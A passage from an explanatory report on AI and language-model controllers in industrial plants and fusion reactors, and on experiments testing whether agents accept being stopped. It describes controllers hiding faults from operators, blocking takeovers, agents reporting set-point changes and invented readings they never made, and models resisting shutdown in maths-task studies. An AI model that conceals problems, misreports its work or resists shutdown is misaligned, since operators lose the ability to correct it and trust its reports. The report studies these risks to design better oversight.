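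The motivating example is a safety driver in an autonomous car who brakes hard just before a collision. Copying the driver would teach the car to brake hard, whereas penalising the intervention teaches it to avoid situations that make braking necessary. The method performed on average two to three times better than the best versions of a standard imitation method, and it also worked on a real robot with a person supervising. It assumes that people are more likely to intervene when the policy is behaving badly, but it doesn't require them to know the best correction.

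Other systems combine a penalty of this kind with an ordinary task reward. *Prioritized Experience-based Reinforcement Learning with Human Guidance for Autonomous Driving* (2021) penalises only the moment the human takes the wheel, on the assumption that people intervene only when the car is driving badly. In *Res-HIL* (2026), a robot-hand system, the penalty covers several steps before the intervention and is strongest for the last one. It applies only to the first few interventions in an episode, so it doesn't dominate the reward for completing the task.

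*UniIntervene* (2026) goes further by having a trained module in the learning system decide when to interrupt the robot and how to recover. The system's objective subtracts a penalty for every intervention. The follow-up, *UniIntervene++* (2026), keeps human takeover outside the system as a safety backstop. That separation would matter in a plant, because a program that is penalized for interventions and also decides when they happen could avoid the penalty by not calling for them.

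An intervention penalty meets the SELECTION condition, that training rewarded avoiding a stop, by design. It can also help the controller learn to tell that a stop is coming (REPRESENTATION). Luo, Dong and colleagues describe an earlier navigation robot by Kahn and colleagues that learned to predict where a user would halt it and then avoided those places.

### Why takeovers might become rarer

A boiler controller trained with such a penalty could reduce takeovers by running the boiler well. If it keeps steam temperature and furnace pressure steady and efficiency good, operators have no need to intervene and leave it on. Designers want this behaviour, and in most plants it is probably the easiest for training to find, because poor control affects many readings at once.

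The controller could also hide the signs that prompt operators to intervene. Suppose operators take over when an oxygen probe in the flue shows too little air. The controller could direct extra air past the probe while coal burned poorly elsewhere in the furnace. It could learn to do this without any concept of an operator if penalties had been rarer in training when the probe read normally. If the plant also calculated efficiency from that probe, the poor combustion might not lower the rest of the reward. A controller that can change alarm settings could hide problems more directly.

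To block a takeover, the controller would need REACH, the ability to affect the stop. It would have to keep the switch from working, for example by writing to the signal that selects manual control. A policy that can only set air and fuel cannot do this, even if training penalised takeovers heavily. DeepThermal had even less access, because its outputs were only numbers on a screen.

Under *RLIF*'s reward, a controller that runs the boiler perfectly and one that perfectly conceals its faults both score zero, the maximum. Adding a task reward helps distinguish them only if it comes from measurements the controller cannot distort. The number of takeovers doesn't distinguish them either. *GAINS* (2026) reports that the share of robot operation under human control fell during training, and interprets this as better performance and less reliance on people. That is reasonable for robot tasks, because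 an observer can see whether the robot has finished the job. Operators can see much of a furnace only through its instruments, so a fall in takeovers there would need to be checked against other evidence, such as laboratory analysis of the ash.

There is no published case of a process-plant controller learning to avoid operator takeover by hiding a problem or blocking the switch. The known examples come from simpler experiments. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) includes a small simulated world with a button that disables the off-switch. In its experiments, Sarsa took interruptions into account, while Q-learning ignored them. Langlois and Everitt cite another experiment, by Saunders and colleagues, in which an agent learned to produce actions that fooled a filter trained to stop dangerous ones.

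These experiments show that ordinary training can produce avoidance when the agent has a way to achieve it, but they provide little evidence of how often this would happen in a plant. The lack of plant cases is also weak evidence that it wouldn't happen, because DeepThermal never had direct control and the published accounts of Yokkaichi and BCOOLER describe no penalty for takeovers.

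## Plants that are hard to run without their controller

When operators take a boiler or a distillation column back from an AI controller, they usually lose some efficiency and little else. In other plants, turning off the controller can end production or damage equipment, which costs the owner a great deal. A plant can depend on its controller in this way whatever the controller's objective is, even if training never rewarded it for staying on. A controller that uses a fixed formula can create as much dependence as a trained policy.

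### A plasma that needs constant control

A tokamak is a ring-shaped fusion device that uses magnetic fields to hold plasma, a very hot electrically charged gas, away from its walls. A vertically stretched plasma keeps its heat better but is unstable. Any drift up or down grows until magnetic coils push the plasma back or the plasma hits the wall. *Vertical Displacement Events in Shaped Tokamaks* (2018) lists failure of the position control system among the causes of such collisions.

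*Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning* (Degrave, Felici and colleagues, 2022) describes an RL controller that DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center tested on TCV, a research tokamak in Switzerland. In each experiment, a conventional controller first formed the plasma. At a preset time, a neural network took over, reading magnetic sensors and setting the voltages of 19 coils 10,000 times a second. The most stretched plasma was 1.9 times as tall as it was wide, and its instability had a growth rate of 1.4 kHz. At that rate, an uncorrected drift grows about fourfold every millisecond, so a drift of 1 mm would reach 10 cm in 3.3 milliseconds, too fast for any operator to take over.

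Much of this dependence comes from the shape the researchers ask for. At a height-to-width ratio of 1.44, the growth rate was 150 Hz, and the same drift would take about 31 milliseconds. When Degrave and colleagues asked only for a steady position and current, the controller made a rounder plasma with no vertical instability, without being told to. At the end of one experiment, it also returned the plasma to its starting condition and reduced the current for a safe shutdown, and some controller has to stay on while this happens.

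An abrupt stop would have lost the TCV controller reward, since perfect control earned 100 points a second, or 0.01 points per step. With a discount factor of 0.99, its horizon was about 100 steps, or 10 milliseconds, which is long enough to include the loss of a strongly stretched plasma. It therefore met the STAKE and HORIZON conditions. But in the published design, none of its outputs could affect when it was switched on or off, so it lacked REACH and had no shutdown incentive. Its simulated runs ended when time ran out or the plasma crossed a limit, and the paper describes none in which an operator intervened.

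Later experiments show that engineers can give a tokamak a fallback. *Reconstruction-free magnetic control of DIII-D plasma with deep reinforcement learning* (Subbotin, Sorokin and colleagues, 2025) reports that an AI replaced the usual shape controller of an American tokamak partway through a discharge (a single run of the machine). A separate loop that corrects the plasma's vertical position 20,000 times a second could stay on alongside the AI. In one discharge the researchers switched this loop off, and the AI held the plasma equally well until the end. If left on, the loop could hold the plasma's vertical position while another shape controller took over from the AI.

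Losing the plasma in a small research machine may only end the experiment, but in a larger machine it can melt the wall. *3D modelling of thermal loads during unmitigated vertical displacement events* (Artola, Redl and colleagues, 2026) analyses a discharge at JET, a large tokamak in England, in which a loss of vertical stability melted part of the beryllium wall and released visible droplets. The simulations suggest that the tungsten wall planned for ITER, a much larger machine, would withstand such events, but the researchers warn that melting in future devices could cause very costly delays. AI control may reach larger machines too. *Google DeepMind partners with fusion startup* (Axios, 2025) reports plans to test DeepMind's software in the operation of SPARC, a reactor under construction in the United States.

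### An oil field run from shore

Aker BP is developing Yggdrasil, an oil and gas field in the Norwegian North Sea that should begin production in 2027. It would be hard to run without its controller because few people will be close enough to take over. In Ulstein's *Yggdrasil defining the future of oil and gas* (2026), Aker BP's Kristian Bay Næss says that a control room in Stavanger will be able to start, run and shut down the whole process plant without manual work offshore. Munin, one of the three platforms, will have no living quarters, lifeboats or helideck, and crews will visit it only on planned campaigns.

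Little of this control will involve AI at first. The control room will start equipment and operate wells using automated sequences, which are programmed series of steps that an operator can launch with one command. Næss expects AI to support maintenance and planning from the first day, with a high degree of autonomy as a long-term aim.

Norway's offshore safety regulator, Havtil (2026), audited the project in May 2026. It found four breaches of the regulations and gave Aker BP until 31 August to explain how it would deal with them. One breach concerned the sequences. Havtil counted about 1,800 of them, most for wells. Aker BP had tried out individual sequences in a simulator, but it had not set criteria for approving them or tested how operators would cope with several running at once.

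Two operators will eventually monitor and run the field from the control room and handle any faults and accidents. A 2025 workload study identified high workload as a risk, even though it assumed the new digital tools would work as intended. Without the sequences, the same two people would presumably have to do the steps one by one. Noise may also make it harder for them to concentrate, since Havtil's inspectors could clearly hear conversations from the neighbouring work areas.

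Havtil also warns that losing power, digital infrastructure or communications could directly affect the ability to control the platforms and bring them to a safe state. Aker BP told the regulator that its process shutdown functions do not rely on the ordinary process controls. If this holds in practice, these functions can shut the field down safely even when nobody can run it by hand. The owner would then lose production until the platforms restarted.

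### What a stop costs

The cost of a controller stop to the plant's owner has three parts:

K = h + bT + pU

Here h is the loss during the handover, such as product that misses its specification while the process settles. The fallback then performs worse than the AI by b per hour for T hours. The last term covers upsets, such as a plant trip or damaged equipment, where p is the chance that the stop causes one and U is its cost.

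The table applies the formula to an eight-hour stop of the AI controller at an invented chemical unit, which earns €2,000 an hour under AI control. All the numbers are illustrative. In the last row, the unit cannot run without its controller, so stopping the controller trips the unit, and restarting the unit takes a further day.

| Fallback control | Handover (h) | Lower performance (bT) | Expected upsets (pU) | Total (K) |
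|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well tuned | €2,000 | €300 × 8 = €2,400 | 2% × €100,000 = €2,000 | €6,400 |
| Neglected | €10,000 | €600 × 8 = €4,800 | 10% × €100,000 = €10,000 | €24,800 |
| None | €48,000 | €2,000 × 8 = €16,000 | 5% × €400,000 = €20,000 | €84,000 |

Much of the cost doesn't depend on how long the stop lasts. With the well-tuned fallback, a one-hour stop still costs €4,300, of which only €300 comes from the fallback's lower performance. Ten such stops cost €43,000, whereas a single ten-hour stop costs €7,000. Managers who see these figures have a reason to avoid short stops, including the ones that would give operators practice. (For very long stops, p should also rise with T, because the fallback has more time in which to fail.)

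In a strongly stretched plasma, the handover and the possible damage account for nearly all of the loss, because the discharge is over within milliseconds. At Yggdrasil, U could be large. Gerhard Koch of Siemens Energy, which supplies control systems to the field, writes in POWER that an offshore field can lose up to a week of production from one misstep during shutdown or startup. Even a 2% chance of losing a week would mean an average loss of more than three hours of production per stop.

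### Narrow margins, idle loops and single suppliers

Owners can also make a stable process depend on its AI controller by using the AI's better control to run closer to a limit. Suppose a reactor must stay below 200°C and the AI holds its temperature with a standard deviation of 1°C. Engineers might choose a set point of 197°C, three standard deviations below the limit. Assuming normally distributed variation, the temperature would exceed 200°C about 0.1% of the time. If the fallback controller has a standard deviation of 3°C, switching to it at the same set point would raise that figure to about 16%. To keep it at 0.1%, operators would have to lower the set point to 191°C before stopping the AI.

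The fallback can deteriorate while it stands idle. Engineers tuned its PID loops for a particular feed, valve and heat exchanger, and all of these change over the years. If the AI writes directly to the valves, nobody sees the loops perform badly until they have to take over. Sometimes no fallback was ever built. Degrave and colleagues kept two separate plasmas in TCV at once for 200 milliseconds. They think existing methods could probably have done the same, but only with a great deal of engineering work. With the AI, they had no immediate need to do that work, and so no occasion to build a fallback.

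Reliance on a single supplier mainly makes a controller harder to replace. An operator may be able to disengage it in seconds, but replacing it with another company's could take months of engineering and testing. According to Koch, Siemens Energy supplies the electrical, instrumentation, control and telecommunication systems for all three Yggdrasil platforms. Using one supplier should make these systems easier to integrate, but a fault in a shared design could affect all three platforms. The field also uses other suppliers. Offshore's *Yggdrasil project sets standard for remote, digital field management* describes online software from Aize and Cognite, with a Microsoft service moving data between applications. Havtil found that the project's many suppliers varied in their cybersecurity.

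### Operators out of practice

Fallback control often includes a person, whose skill also changes. The psychologist Bainbridge (1983) described the problem in *Ironies of Automation*. An experienced process operator moves a plant to a new level smoothly, with as few actions as possible, while an inexperienced one makes it swing around the target. Physical skills deteriorate when people don't use them, so experienced operators of an automated plant can gradually come to control it like inexperienced ones. An operator who takes over must also work out what has gone wrong, which is a separate skill.

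More recent evidence comes from process plants. Chemical Processing's *Study Reveals Advanced Process Control Can Degrade Operator Skills* discusses a study of operators who work with advanced process control, software that coordinates several control loops. The expert interviewed says it would be easier to schedule practice if the decline in skill took four months to appear, which implies it starts sooner. One study of conventional software doesn't show how quickly operators would lose skill under an AI controller, but the mechanism is the same, because both make the adjustments that the operator used to make.

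Operators who are out of practice also face a harder task than before. *Advanced Applications in Process Control and Training Needs* notes that a modern control system can have thousands of connected variables spread over hundreds of screens, so operators have to follow many interactions at once. An operator who takes over from software that adjusted several variables together has to understand how they interact, often when the process is already disturbed. New staff may never have controlled the process by hand. At Yggdrasil, operators who always use the automated sequences could lack that experience from the start.

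### Putting a fixed formula in the controller's place

Engineers can separate dependence on an AI controller from the AI's incentive to resist shutdown by replacing the AI with a fixed formula that controls the process equally well, then working out what a stop would cost. In the reactor example, suppose a PID loop also held the temperature to within a standard deviation of 1°C. The owner would still run at 197°C, the idle fallback would still be badly tuned and the operators would still be out of practice, so every term in K would stay the same. But the PID loop would have no incentive to resist shutdown, because it only responds to the temperature error and has no objective that a stop could frustrate.

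Experiments at EXL-50U, a Chinese tokamak, came close to this substitution on a real machine. In *Reinforcement learning for vertical position control on the EXL-50U spherical tokamak*, Xing, Ma and colleagues (2026) compared an RL policy with the machine's usual PID loop in seven discharges. The PID loop controlled the plasma's height for 100 milliseconds and the RL policy for the next 100. Both typically kept the average error between 1 and 5 mm, and the RL policy used less coil voltage every time. The plasma would have needed constant correction from either controller. In an earlier series of 251 discharges, 95 ended in a sudden loss of the plasma, and Xing and colleagues attribute 77% of those losses to vertical displacement. EXL-50U evidently depends on vertical control even though its usual controller is a PID loop.

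In one discharge, the RL policy controlled the plasma less well as the current fell, and the plasma moved widely after control returned to the usual system. In another, the plasma also left its target after the usual system took over from a linear-quadratic regulator, a fixed formula whose settings engineers calculate from a model of the machine. Two discharges under different conditions can't establish why the plasma moved, but an observer who saw only the first might have blamed the AI for a problem that also occurred after a fixed formula had been in control.

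The substitute has to match the AI's ordinary control performance without copying everything it does. A frozen copy of the AI's neural network would be a fixed calculation, but it would keep any tendency to avoid stops that the AI had learned in training. Engineers should therefore build the substitute from the process measurements and control targets alone, without rewarding it for longer running times. They can then stop each controller in a simulator under the same conditions. Problems that occur with both are due to the plant's dependence on a controller. Any additional problem that occurs only with the AI needs investigation, because it could come from learned avoidance, a software fault or an awkward operating state.

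For some tasks, such as setting the two valves at Yokkaichi, no known formula performs as well as the AI. Engineers could still make the comparison in a simulator by giving a simple formula extra information, such as the exact future weather, until it matched the AI.

A controller can also have an incentive to avoid shutdown when the plant barely depends on it. This was the case in the version of the tank example where the controller's reward ended at a handover that barely affected the tank. If the reward still counts the plant's performance after a stop, a better fallback reduces both the plant's dependence on the controller and the controller's incentive to avoid shutdown.

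### Making stops cheaper

Regularly tuning the fallback reduces all three terms in K. To tune it, engineers have to disturb the process slightly and see how it responds, which takes time and can spoil some product. Lowering the reactor's set point before a handover reduces the risk of an upset, but the plant produces somewhat less during the transition.

A smooth transfer prevents the valve from jumping when the fallback takes over. Suppose the AI has a valve 60% open, and the PID loop sets the opening to 1.5 points per degree of error, plus an accumulated term. If the error is 2 degrees, the loop should start with an accumulated term of 57, because 1.5 × 2 + 57 = 60. If the term were still 42 from the loop's last use, the valve would move to 45% at once. Correcting the term needs only some programming and testing, but it doesn't help a badly tuned loop after the first moment.

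Regular drills keep operators in practice and reveal faults in the fallback. According to Chemical Processing, some plants already run without advanced control for this purpose, but the money lost makes it very expensive training. In the invented chemical unit, a one-hour drill in calm conditions might carry a 0.5% chance of an upset and cost €2,800, or €33,600 a year if operators hold one each month. If drills and tuning together turn a neglected fallback into a well-tuned one, each unplanned eight-hour stop would cost €18,400 less, so the drills would pay for themselves at about two such stops a year, before counting the cost of the tuning. Simulator sessions are cheaper and can include emergencies that nobody would stage on a live plant, but they teach operators only about the faults the simulator contains.

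An owner can depend less on a supplier by paying for access to the trained model, its simulator and full documentation of how the model connects to the plant. A second supplier offers more protection but adds another licence and another system to maintain.

Keeping people close to the equipment is probably the most expensive measure. Marine Technology News' *Ivar Aasen Now Operated from Land* describes another Aker BP platform, which the company built with two identical control rooms, one on board and one onshore in Trondheim. About 70 people still worked on the platform after control moved to land. Havtil reports that staff on Yggdrasil's central platform will be able to monitor the field, but control will normally stay in Stavanger. Aker BP hopes eventually to leave that platform unmanned for four weeks out of every six.

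## Language-model agents as plant supervisors

Practice only helps if a plant still has people to train. Honeywell, a large supplier of plant control systems, cites a projection that about 40% of the industrial workforce will retire within ten years. Honeywell and several other suppliers sell AI for the work that conventional control leaves to operators, which is noticing that something is wrong, working out why and choosing a response. Much of the knowledge needed for this work is in written procedures, drawings and shift logs, so engineers have turned to general-purpose language models.

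By October 2026, suppliers had given language models very little control. Suppliers say the models in their process-plant products advise operators or help prepare procedures in advance. Researchers have gone further by letting language models change set points on real industrial equipment in South Korea.

### What the suppliers offer

Honeywell's Experion Operations Assistant only advises operators, who make any changes themselves. It uses language models to analyse site data in real time and warn of developing problems, according to NCN Online's *Honeywell Unveils Commercial Launch of AI-Powered Control Room Assistant Following Successful Pilot*. BIC Magazine reports that in a pilot at TotalEnergies' Port Arthur refinery in Texas, it forecast five potential events an average of 12 minutes before the alarms. These results are preliminary, come from the companies themselves, and don't include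 a count of false warnings. Emerson (2026) likewise says that its Ovation AI Agents for power and water plants recommend actions while operators remain in command.

Experion Cognition, which Honeywell (2026) introduced in June, is meant to make "automated decisions" as well as recommendations. Control Global's *Honeywell previews Experion Cognition release* (2026) reports that a small language model on the plant's own computers reads written procedures and converts them into automated work instructions, which the plant's experts check before operators can use them. Colin Hams, the Honeywell manager who presented the product, said it does not generate these instructions while the plant is running, because AI can make things up. During operation, separate agents look for faulty sensors, find unusual patterns by machine learning, or apply fixed rules. On this account, a general-purpose model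 helps write the response but is not in the control loop when the system carries it out.

It is less clear who approves each action. In Control Global's *Experion puts an expert AI assistant at each user’s elbow* (2026), Honeywell's Graeme Laycock says the system makes changes that the user has approved, and that users can pause it, review its plan and refuse. Control Global's *Experion updates advance modular upgrades, AI operations and cybersecurity* (2026) reports that it can "autonomously execute approved actions". These accounts can both be true if operators approve some actions in advance. According to Control Global's *Honeywell offers virtual angels for your shoulder*, users can also type a standing instruction, such as reducing a feed rate if a temperature reaches a certain value, which the assistant asks them to confirm. By default, Experion has no access to the safety controller.

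The most concrete automatic action Honeywell has described is replacing a drifting sensor's reading with a calculated value. This can be a sensible repair, but operators also use readings to decide whether to take over. Software that can replace readings may therefore influence that decision more than software that moves a valve. Showing the raw reading beside the calculated one would reduce that influence.

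Honeywell presents the petrochemical company Borouge International as the industry's first user of autonomous AI operations, at its Ruwais complex in Abu Dhabi. The project so far is a proof of concept in a live plant. WAM's *Borouge advances industry-first AI-powered autonomous operations* (2026) reported its completion in January and listed potential benefits of up to 20% higher efficiency and 20% less downtime. The companies have not published measured gains, a list of the signals the agents could change, or the number of actions operators had to approve.

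Honeywell is also cautious about buildings, where mistakes are usually less dangerous than in a chemical plant. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Honeywell Technologies launches a 'brain behind the building' with Nvidia and Dell*, reports that the company's Forge Cognition platform for buildings has an autonomous mode, but Honeywell has not switched it on and expects to keep people in the loop for two to three years. TechTarget reports that across industry, too, agents mostly coordinate work and recommend actions, and few are in production use.

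### A planner whose proposals must pass a simulation

Researchers have tried language models much closer to the equipment. In *Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs*, Vyas and Mercangöz (2025) used a language model to set the power of two heaters on a laboratory rig. The model held the average temperature about as well as a PID loop.

*From Detection to Action* (Vyas, Gill and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from Imperial College London and Helmut Schmidt University in Hamburg, uses language models at a higher level of control, to recover from faults. Conventional software detects and identifies the fault. A language model then consults a database of plant knowledge and chooses an operating state to aim for, and a second language-model step turns that choice into commands or new set points. The system tests these on a digital twin, which simulates the plant. A fixed program called the validator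 then checks the simulated result against interlocks, operating limits, recovery time and what the valves and pumps can do.

Vyas, Gill and colleagues (2026), in *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents*, express this loop formally. Slightly simplified, it is

a ~ π(· | x, f, k, h)

apply a only if V(x, a) = accept

where x is the state of the plant, f the fault, k the retrieved plant knowledge and h the reasons for earlier rejections. The language model π proposes an action a, and the validator V accepts or rejects it. After a rejection, the reason is added to h and the model tries again. If the attempts run out, control passes to an engineered fallback.

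The tests used two simulated units and two small, older OpenAI models. The first unit fills and empties four tanks in sequence, and the agent chooses which pumps and valves to switch on. In the second, PID loops control a reactor's temperature, level and feed, and the agent changes only their set points. The table shows how many of the ten runs for each fault ended in recovery.

| Unit | Fault | GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-4o-mini |
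|---|---|---|---|
| Tanks | Pump failure | 10 | 10 |
| Tanks | Degraded pump | 10 | 5 |
| Tanks | Clogging | 10 | 10 |
| Tanks | Faulty sensor | 10 | 6 |
| Tanks | Leak | 10 | 10 |
| Reactor | Fouled cooling surface | 8 | 9 |
| Reactor | Degraded pump | 10 | 10 |
| Reactor | Cooling valve stuck nearly closed | 10 | 4 |

For the tanks, Vyas and colleagues give totals of 60 out of 60 and 51 out of 60. That is ten more runs per model than these faults account for, which the ten fault-free runs each model also had would explain. On the tanks, GPT-4o-mini never left out a pump or valve it needed. With the degraded pump it switched on too much, and with the faulty sensor it used a bypass when the normal route still worked. GPT-4.1-mini took an average of 33 seconds per fault on the tanks and 52 on the reactor, which is fast enough for slow processes but far too slow for anything like a tokamak.

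The validator can test a proposal only against faults that engineers have modelled, and the approach assumes that the simulation matches the plant. The simulation covers the process but not the operators. If a proposal kept the reactor safe but left it in a state where site rules forbid a handover, none of the published checks would reject it for that reason.

The reactor tests counted a run as a failure if the fallback took over, even when the plant kept running. That is reasonable for measuring whether the language model can do the job. But if developers used the same score to train or choose agents, they would favour agents that avoid handing over control, which would meet the SELECTION condition. They could prevent this by recording a timely handover as a separate outcome with no penalty.

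### A dry-room agent on real equipment

Joo and Kim (2026), in *Narrow and Deep*, tested agents on a plant at the Korea Institute of Energy Research that supplies very dry air to a test chamber. It consists of commercial equipment, and several research groups use it daily. The agents could change it only through a fixed safety layer, which checked every command in this order:

1. Is this set point on the list for the run?
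2. Is the value within the permitted range?
3. Has a person written to the plant recently?
4. Does the change respect the limits on each step, on the change per hour and in total, and on the waiting time between changes?

The layer wrote each accepted value, read it back, and logged every command, including those it refused.

The third check gives people priority over the agent. If an operator changes a set point, the layer presumably refuses the agent's commands for a while, which gives the operator a temporary controller stop without having to find a switch or ask the agent to stop. Joo and Kim do not say how long this pause lasts. An operator who wanted the agent off for the rest of the shift would still need a separate stop.

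Most of the 14 live runs used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model with about 750 billion parameters. In eight runs the agent had to raise the dew point of the air leaving the chamber into a set band, and in six it had to raise the chamber temperature by 0.6°C. It reached the target in 12 runs, within about 20 minutes for dew point and about an hour for temperature. The other two runs started with an unusually warm chamber, so they don't show whether the agent could have succeeded.

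The layer rejected 25 of the 61 commands. Fifteen named a set point that was not allowed in that run, nine exceeded the limit on total change, and one was too large a step. The agents knew the goal but not which set point they could use, so they had to learn this from rejections. In one run, the layer rejected an agent's command to change the drying rotor, and ten seconds later the agent tried the humidity set point, which was allowed. These rejections are not evidence of defiance, although one agent kept requesting changes after using up its total allowance, and that run ended after five rejections in a row. Nobody else wrote to the plant during any run, so the third check never had to stop an agent.

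In at least four runs, the agents reported set-point changes that they had not made. One issued no command for more than three hours while reporting five changes, and it invented readings to confirm four of them. When it detected that the set point had not moved, it attributed this to the plant. An operator who relied on such reports might leave an idle agent in charge, so false reports can delay a takeover even if the agent has no incentive to avoid one. Joo and Kim conclude that the safety layer's log, not the agent's account, should be the record of what happened.

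### From avoiding a trip to avoiding a stop

The tutorial describes an operator's task during a fault as moving the plant to a safe mode "without triggering a shutdown". Avoiding a plant trip is therefore part of the assignment for an agent that takes over this task.

A model instructed to prevent plant shutdowns could apply that instruction to its own shutdown, because the same word is used for both. It may later receive the message "I'm shutting you down", and it has to recognise that this means something different. Engineers can largely avoid this confusion by using separate terms for a plant trip and a controller stop.

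Clear terms don't help if the agent expects the plant to be more likely to trip once someone else takes over. Let q(on) be the chance of a trip if the agent continues, q(stopped) the chance if it is stopped, and L the loss from a trip, as the agent's objective counts it. Trip avoidance then contributes

(q(stopped) − q(on)) × L

to the agent's stake in staying on. If a trip costs €100,000 and the chances are 20% after a takeover and 5% otherwise, the contribution is €15,000. If the operator would do equally well, it is zero, and if the operator would do better, the agent's own objective favours handing over. The agent can only estimate these chances, though, and a model that overrates its recovery plan will also overrate what a takeover would cost.

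An agent instructed to avoid a trip need not resist being stopped, because a controller stop leaves the plant running and the agent can hand over control without violating the instruction. In the fault-recovery framework, the agent hands over to the fallback when it runs out of attempts. Avoiding a trip can also require cutting production. In the fouling test, full cooling could no longer control the reactor's temperature, and the validated response was to reduce the feed, so the reactor generated less heat and made less product.

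Engineers can also tell the agent in its instructions that an operator may take over at any time and that this does not count against it. None of these plant prototypes tested whether a model would comply, so the experiments on shutdown in language-model agents are a better guide.

### The five conditions with a target of several weeks

Suppose a plant gives a language-model agent the task of producing 10,000 tonnes in 20 days. The agent can reason while it runs, use software tools and keep notes from one session to the next. All five conditions are easier for this agent to meet than for the column controller at Yokkaichi, though the reasons differ by condition.

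An agent's reach, meaning its ability to affect a stop, depends on its tools. The dry-room agents could change one set point per run. A supervisor working for weeks would probably also need to message operators, read maintenance schedules, edit files and start other programs. It could then ask an operator to wait, or move its task to another computer. Even an entry in the shift log could influence whether the next shift leaves the agent on, and Honeywell's assistant already records activity in the shift log. The company also says that Experion Cognition can draft control strategies and operator displays for a new boiler from a plain-language request. Software with that role could affect far more than a set point if nobody reviewed its drafts.

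A language model largely meets the REPRESENTATION condition before it is connected to the plant, because it already has the concept of an off switch. It can also get information about a particular stop from a message or a schedule. In Joo and Kim's tests on recorded data, the agents could read a log of control actions. One task was to diagnose a series of set-point changes made from outside the agent's server. A supervisor with a similar log could identify when people had intervened and under what conditions.

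The STAKE depends on how the manager words the target. If the plant makes 500 tonnes a day with the agent and 490 with its fallback, a permanent stop after ten days leaves it short of the target, at 9,900 tonnes. Even an eight-hour stop loses about 3.3 tonnes, so the plant would miss a target with no slack. If the target were 9,800 tonnes, the fallback could reach it alone, and an agent that cared only about reaching the target would lose nothing by being stopped. A manager can greatly reduce the stake by setting a target the fallback can meet, but this gives the agent less reason to exceed it.

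The agent's planning horizon also comes from the instruction, since there is no discount factor to set. But with a 20-day target, a shutdown next week is relevant to the agent only if it keeps track of the target for that long. In the dry-room tests, a program had to prompt the agents every ten minutes to continue, and one agent still did nothing for three hours.

Memory can extend an agent's horizon beyond a single session, depending on how the model receives it. When Joo and Kim left lessons from past incidents in a searchable operating journal, the agents searched it in only 4 of 80 diagnosis trials, but they did use lessons placed directly in their instructions. If an automatic summary of earlier sessions included that operators took over whenever the agent raised the feed quickly, the agent could act on this in the next session without retraining. It might raise the feed more slowly,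 which could be better operation, or it might raise it quickly when nobody was watching.

The SELECTION condition no longer depends on training that included takeovers, because a language model may work out a method while running, using what it knows about people and software. The agent that switched from the rotor to the humidity set point after a refusal was doing its job by looking for another way to reach its goal. The same ability would help an agent get around a stop if it had a reason to, so engineers who want to rule this out have to rely mainly on limiting its tools and on how they define its task.

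### Agents that only set targets

The reactor tests and the dry room both used a mixed design, in which the agent sets targets and conventional controllers adjust the equipment to meet them. Rosenthal's simulated column, described earlier, works the same way. In their tutorial, Vyas and colleagues recommend leaving low-level control to conventional controllers, partly because language models can propose impossible actions and ignore the limits of valves and pumps.

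This design also makes stopping the agent much less disruptive. The PID loops are already running when the operator disengages the agent, so they only have to stop accepting new targets. They stay in regular use, whereas they sit idle in a plant whose AI moves the valves directly. Losing less in the handover can also give the agent less reason to resist being stopped.

The remaining difficulty is that an agent's last targets stay in force after the operator stops it. Suppose an agent raises a reactor's feed and plans to increase the cooling ten minutes later. If the operator stops the agent before then, the loops will hold the higher feed without the extra cooling. The validator could require every step to be safe even if no further step follows, or each target could expire after a set time and return to a default. The test program restored the original set point after each dry-room run and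 checked it. This approach is practical when a safe default exists.

A mixed design limits only what the agent sends to the process controllers. Its safety checks would not cover a message asking the night shift to leave the agent on until morning, so an agent that can message staff needs separate limits on those messages.

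## Experiments on whether language-model agents accept being stopped

The trials of language models in plants did not settle whether a model would let an operator stop it. Researchers have tested this in other settings, including arithmetic problems, a robot dog, programming work and the email of a fictional company. They report resistance rates from zero to 97%. Much of that range comes from differences in what they told the models and what they counted as resistance.

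### Arithmetic problems and a shutdown warning

The largest study is *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026), from Palisade Research, a group that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour. It reports more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models. Thorstad (2026) describes the procedure in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*. A model worked through a list of maths problems, running a command to fetch each one. Partway through, it received a message that the next use of the command would start a script to shut it down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems.

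OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of trials. When the user's message told them to allow a shutdown, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 67% when the message added that this applied even if the task was unfinished. It fell to 2% only when the message said that allowing shutdown took priority over "literally any other instruction".

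Schlatter and colleagues report interference rates of up to 97% even when models were explicitly told not to interfere. Models were less likely to obey this instruction when it was in the system prompt, the standing text a developer uses to set up a model, than when it was in the user's message. The 97% presumably comes from tests with the instruction in the system prompt, since the highest rate Thorstad gives for a user's message is 72%. Lower obedience to the system prompt is a problem for plants because a supplier would naturally put a permanent rule about stops there.

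Thorstad is cautious about generalising from this study. It used a single task in which nothing was at stake, and when models were told to allow a shutdown, most of the resistance came from one of the thirteen, Grok 4. He thinks the results for the other twelve could count as evidence against widespread resistance. This applies only to models given that instruction, because without it o3 and GPT-5 resisted about as often as Grok 4.

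### The dispute over ambiguous instructions

Google DeepMind's interpretability team argues in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* that models resisted because their instructions conflicted. The user had told them to finish the problems and also to accept a shutdown that made finishing impossible, without saying which mattered more. The team built a similar environment and ran Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,000 times under each of five conditions.

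| Instructions to the model | Immediate compliance |
|---|---|
| No mention of shutdown before the warning | 7% |
| A shutdown message may come, and the model must comply | 84% |
| Shutdown takes priority over every other instruction | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model will replace this one, which will be wiped | 100% |
| Shut down after finishing the task | 100% |

The 7% overstates the problem because Google DeepMind counted any action other than immediately triggering the shutdown as non-compliance, including trying to save results or submit answers early. Palisade counted only successful interference. An operator would prefer Palisade's definition, as long as the agent stops soon after saving or submitting its work.

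Gemini's written reasoning supports the explanation. Whenever the model was warned of a shutdown and still failed to comply, it wrote that it needed to complete its task or avoid losing its work. In 89% of those cases, it also raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the puzzle. One of the researchers compared the set-up to an escape room, where a player told that taking the key will end the game would look for a way around the rule.

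The clearer wording also eliminated resistance in o3 and o4-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, over 500 runs. Besides setting a priority, it told the models to comply by continuing to request the next problem. Gemini had sometimes produced no command, apparently as a way of accepting the shutdown. The test counted this as a failure, although most operators would consider an agent that does nothing to be stopped.

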